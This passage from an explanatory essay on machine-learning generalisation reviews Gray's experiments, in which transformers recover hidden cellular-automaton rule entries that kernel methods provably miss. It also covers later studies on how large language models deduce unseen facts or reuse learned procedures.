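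Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose output is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one bit (011, 101 and 110) give 0. The three that differ in two bits give 1, and 000 gives 0. If an example's vote has weight $w_1$, $w_2$ or $w_3$ depending on how many bits differ, and the weights don't rise with distance, then

$$\underbrace{3w_1+w_3}_{\text{votes for 0}}\;\ge\;\underbrace{3w_2}_{\text{votes for 1}}$$

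The wrong answer wins or, at best, ties. This holds for all eight patterns, because changing any bit changes the XOR. Gray also proved that regression with a Gaussian kernel gets the hidden entry wrong, even though it can use negative coefficients, and so do standard decision trees.

These proofs don't cover every kernel. A kernel that equals 1 when two patterns differ in an even number of bits and −1 otherwise would give the right answer, but choosing it requires knowing that the rule is about parity.

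The missing output can still be deduced because it affects the next step. If a row contains 0 0 1 1 1 0 0, the middle five of these cells become 1 0 ? 0 1 after one step, where the question mark is the hidden output. After a second step, the cell at the center of 1 0 ? becomes 0, and the model does get feedback on this cell. The rule's visible entries map 100 to 1 and 101 to 0, so the question mark must be 1. Gray checked with an equation solver that one step never determines the hidden outputs and two steps always do.

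Gray's two-layer transformer predicted four steps in a row. In the main version, its predicted probabilities became the next input. If it gave the wrong value for the hidden pattern, its later predictions went wrong too. The gradient of those later errors then passed back through the earlier prediction and corrected it.

| Rule and training | Average accuracy on hidden outputs | Successful runs |
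|---|---|---|
| XOR, 50 epochs, each of the eight patterns hidden in turn | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| XOR, 220 epochs, the six patterns that had never succeeded | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |
| Five-cell rule, probabilities passed on | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 first | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Five-cell rule, one step only | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

For XOR, a run counts as successful if it gets at least 70% of the hidden outputs right, and the best runs reached 100%. After 220 epochs, all ten runs had succeeded for four of the six patterns, while three runs had succeeded for one of the remaining patterns and four for the other. In two fully successful models, Gray fitted a polynomial to the outputs and found the product terms that XOR requires.

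Random forests predicted none of the hidden outputs correctly from the input bits, but they predicted 94% to 100% correctly from the final vectors of the successful transformers. The rule therefore comes from the features the network builds, and as in modular addition, a method based on the examples can succeed once those features are suitable.

The five-cell rule has 32 patterns, of which Gray hid eight. It isn't pure XOR, so there is no proof that interpolation fails on it, but it shows how the training set-up affects the result. Always guessing the most common output would score 62.5%, so the model learned essentially nothing about the hidden patterns from training on one step. No learner could have deduced the missing outputs from one step, so that failure is little evidence about transformers. The failure with rounded predictions is more informative, because the evidence was available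 but the models rarely learned from it. On another three-cell rule, rounding worked somewhat more often, succeeding in 10 of 60 runs on patterns that a vote of the three nearest neighbours would get wrong.

The number of visible patterns also matters. All ten runs succeeded with 14 of the 32 patterns hidden, but none succeeded with 16 hidden.

So Gray's result refutes the claim that a transformer can't, even in principle, do more than rely on similarity to its training inputs. The title's "never seen" needs qualifying, because the model saw many consequences of the missing entry. The result also isn't specific to transformers, since a small convolutional network, which by design uses only nearby cells, reached 100%. And it doesn't contradict Domingos's theorem. If Gray had trained the same network by gradient descent with tiny steps, the theorem would have applied, and the network could still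 have computed XOR.

The bigger obstacle to applying this result to language models is how they are trained. Recovery was reliable here because gradients passed through the model's own earlier predictions. Ordinary pretraining has no such gradients, because the model predicts each token from the actual text before it.

### Combining operations in a new order

Gray's second experiment used ordinary next-token training. The model received five numbers $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $u$, each between 0 and 63, where

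$$(a\circ_1b)\circ_2c=d$$

for two unknown operations, such as XOR followed by OR. It had to identify both operations, write out $e=a\circ_1b$, and then compute $e\circ_2u$. With seven possible operations there are 49 ordered pairs. Gray left one pair out of training, tested the model on it, and repeated this for all 49.

The transformer averaged 41.8% accuracy on the missing pairs, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. Kernel ridge regression, a kernel machine with a penalty on large coefficients, averaged 4.3%. Nearest neighbours and a simple feed-forward network scored 0%. When Gray trained the model to name the operations without writing the intermediate results, accuracy on XOR followed by OR fell from 73% to 29%.

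The comparison with kernels is weaker evidence here than in the first experiment. There is no proof that similarity-based methods must fail, and the kernel methods treated the numbers as quantities, although the operations act on their binary digits. For example, 31 and 32 are adjacent as quantities but differ in all six binary digits.

The model had also practised all seven operations in other pairs, so only the combination was new. Another of Gray's baselines estimated a table for each operation from the training examples, then searched for a pair of operations that fitted the five numbers. It scored over 99% on the seven pairs that Gray reports in detail, far above the transformer. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that the model compares whole examples with one another, but not against the idea that it uses lookup tables and can chain several lookups.

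### Evidence from larger models

In a large model, it is much harder to show that an answer was absent from the training text. Fine-tuning on invented facts partly avoids this problem. In a 2024 experiment that resembles Gray's, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and a city labelled only with a code number. The models could then identify the hidden city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although no training document contained that fact. This kind of deduction was unreliable, particularly in the smaller model.

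Earlier work found that language models can fail at a much simpler deduction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as a person's name followed by a description. When asked who fitted the description, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. An associative memory would behave the same way, since a matrix that turns a key into a value doesn't turn the value back into the key.

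Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) estimated which pretraining documents most affected the answers of two models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Their method, influence functions, compares gradients much as the tangent kernel does. The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but usually not to mathematical ones. Instead, the same documents tended to influence many mathematical questions of the same type, often by demonstrating a method in words or code. The models still drew on examples for these questions, but apparently took a procedure from them rather than an answer.

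Feucht and colleagues found in 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months with the same hidden units it uses to add ordinary numbers. This is more direct evidence of a reusable procedure, and it comes from interventions inside the model. But months and sums are both common in training text, so the study can't show that the model worked out a rule it had never seen.

A model that has learned a procedure may not apply it reliably. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that accuracy usually fell. Adding one irrelevant sentence cut accuracy by up to 65%, though by considerably less in the strongest model they tested. These changes would not affect a model that applied the right method every time. But the models still solved many of the altered problems, and they were well behind today's best.
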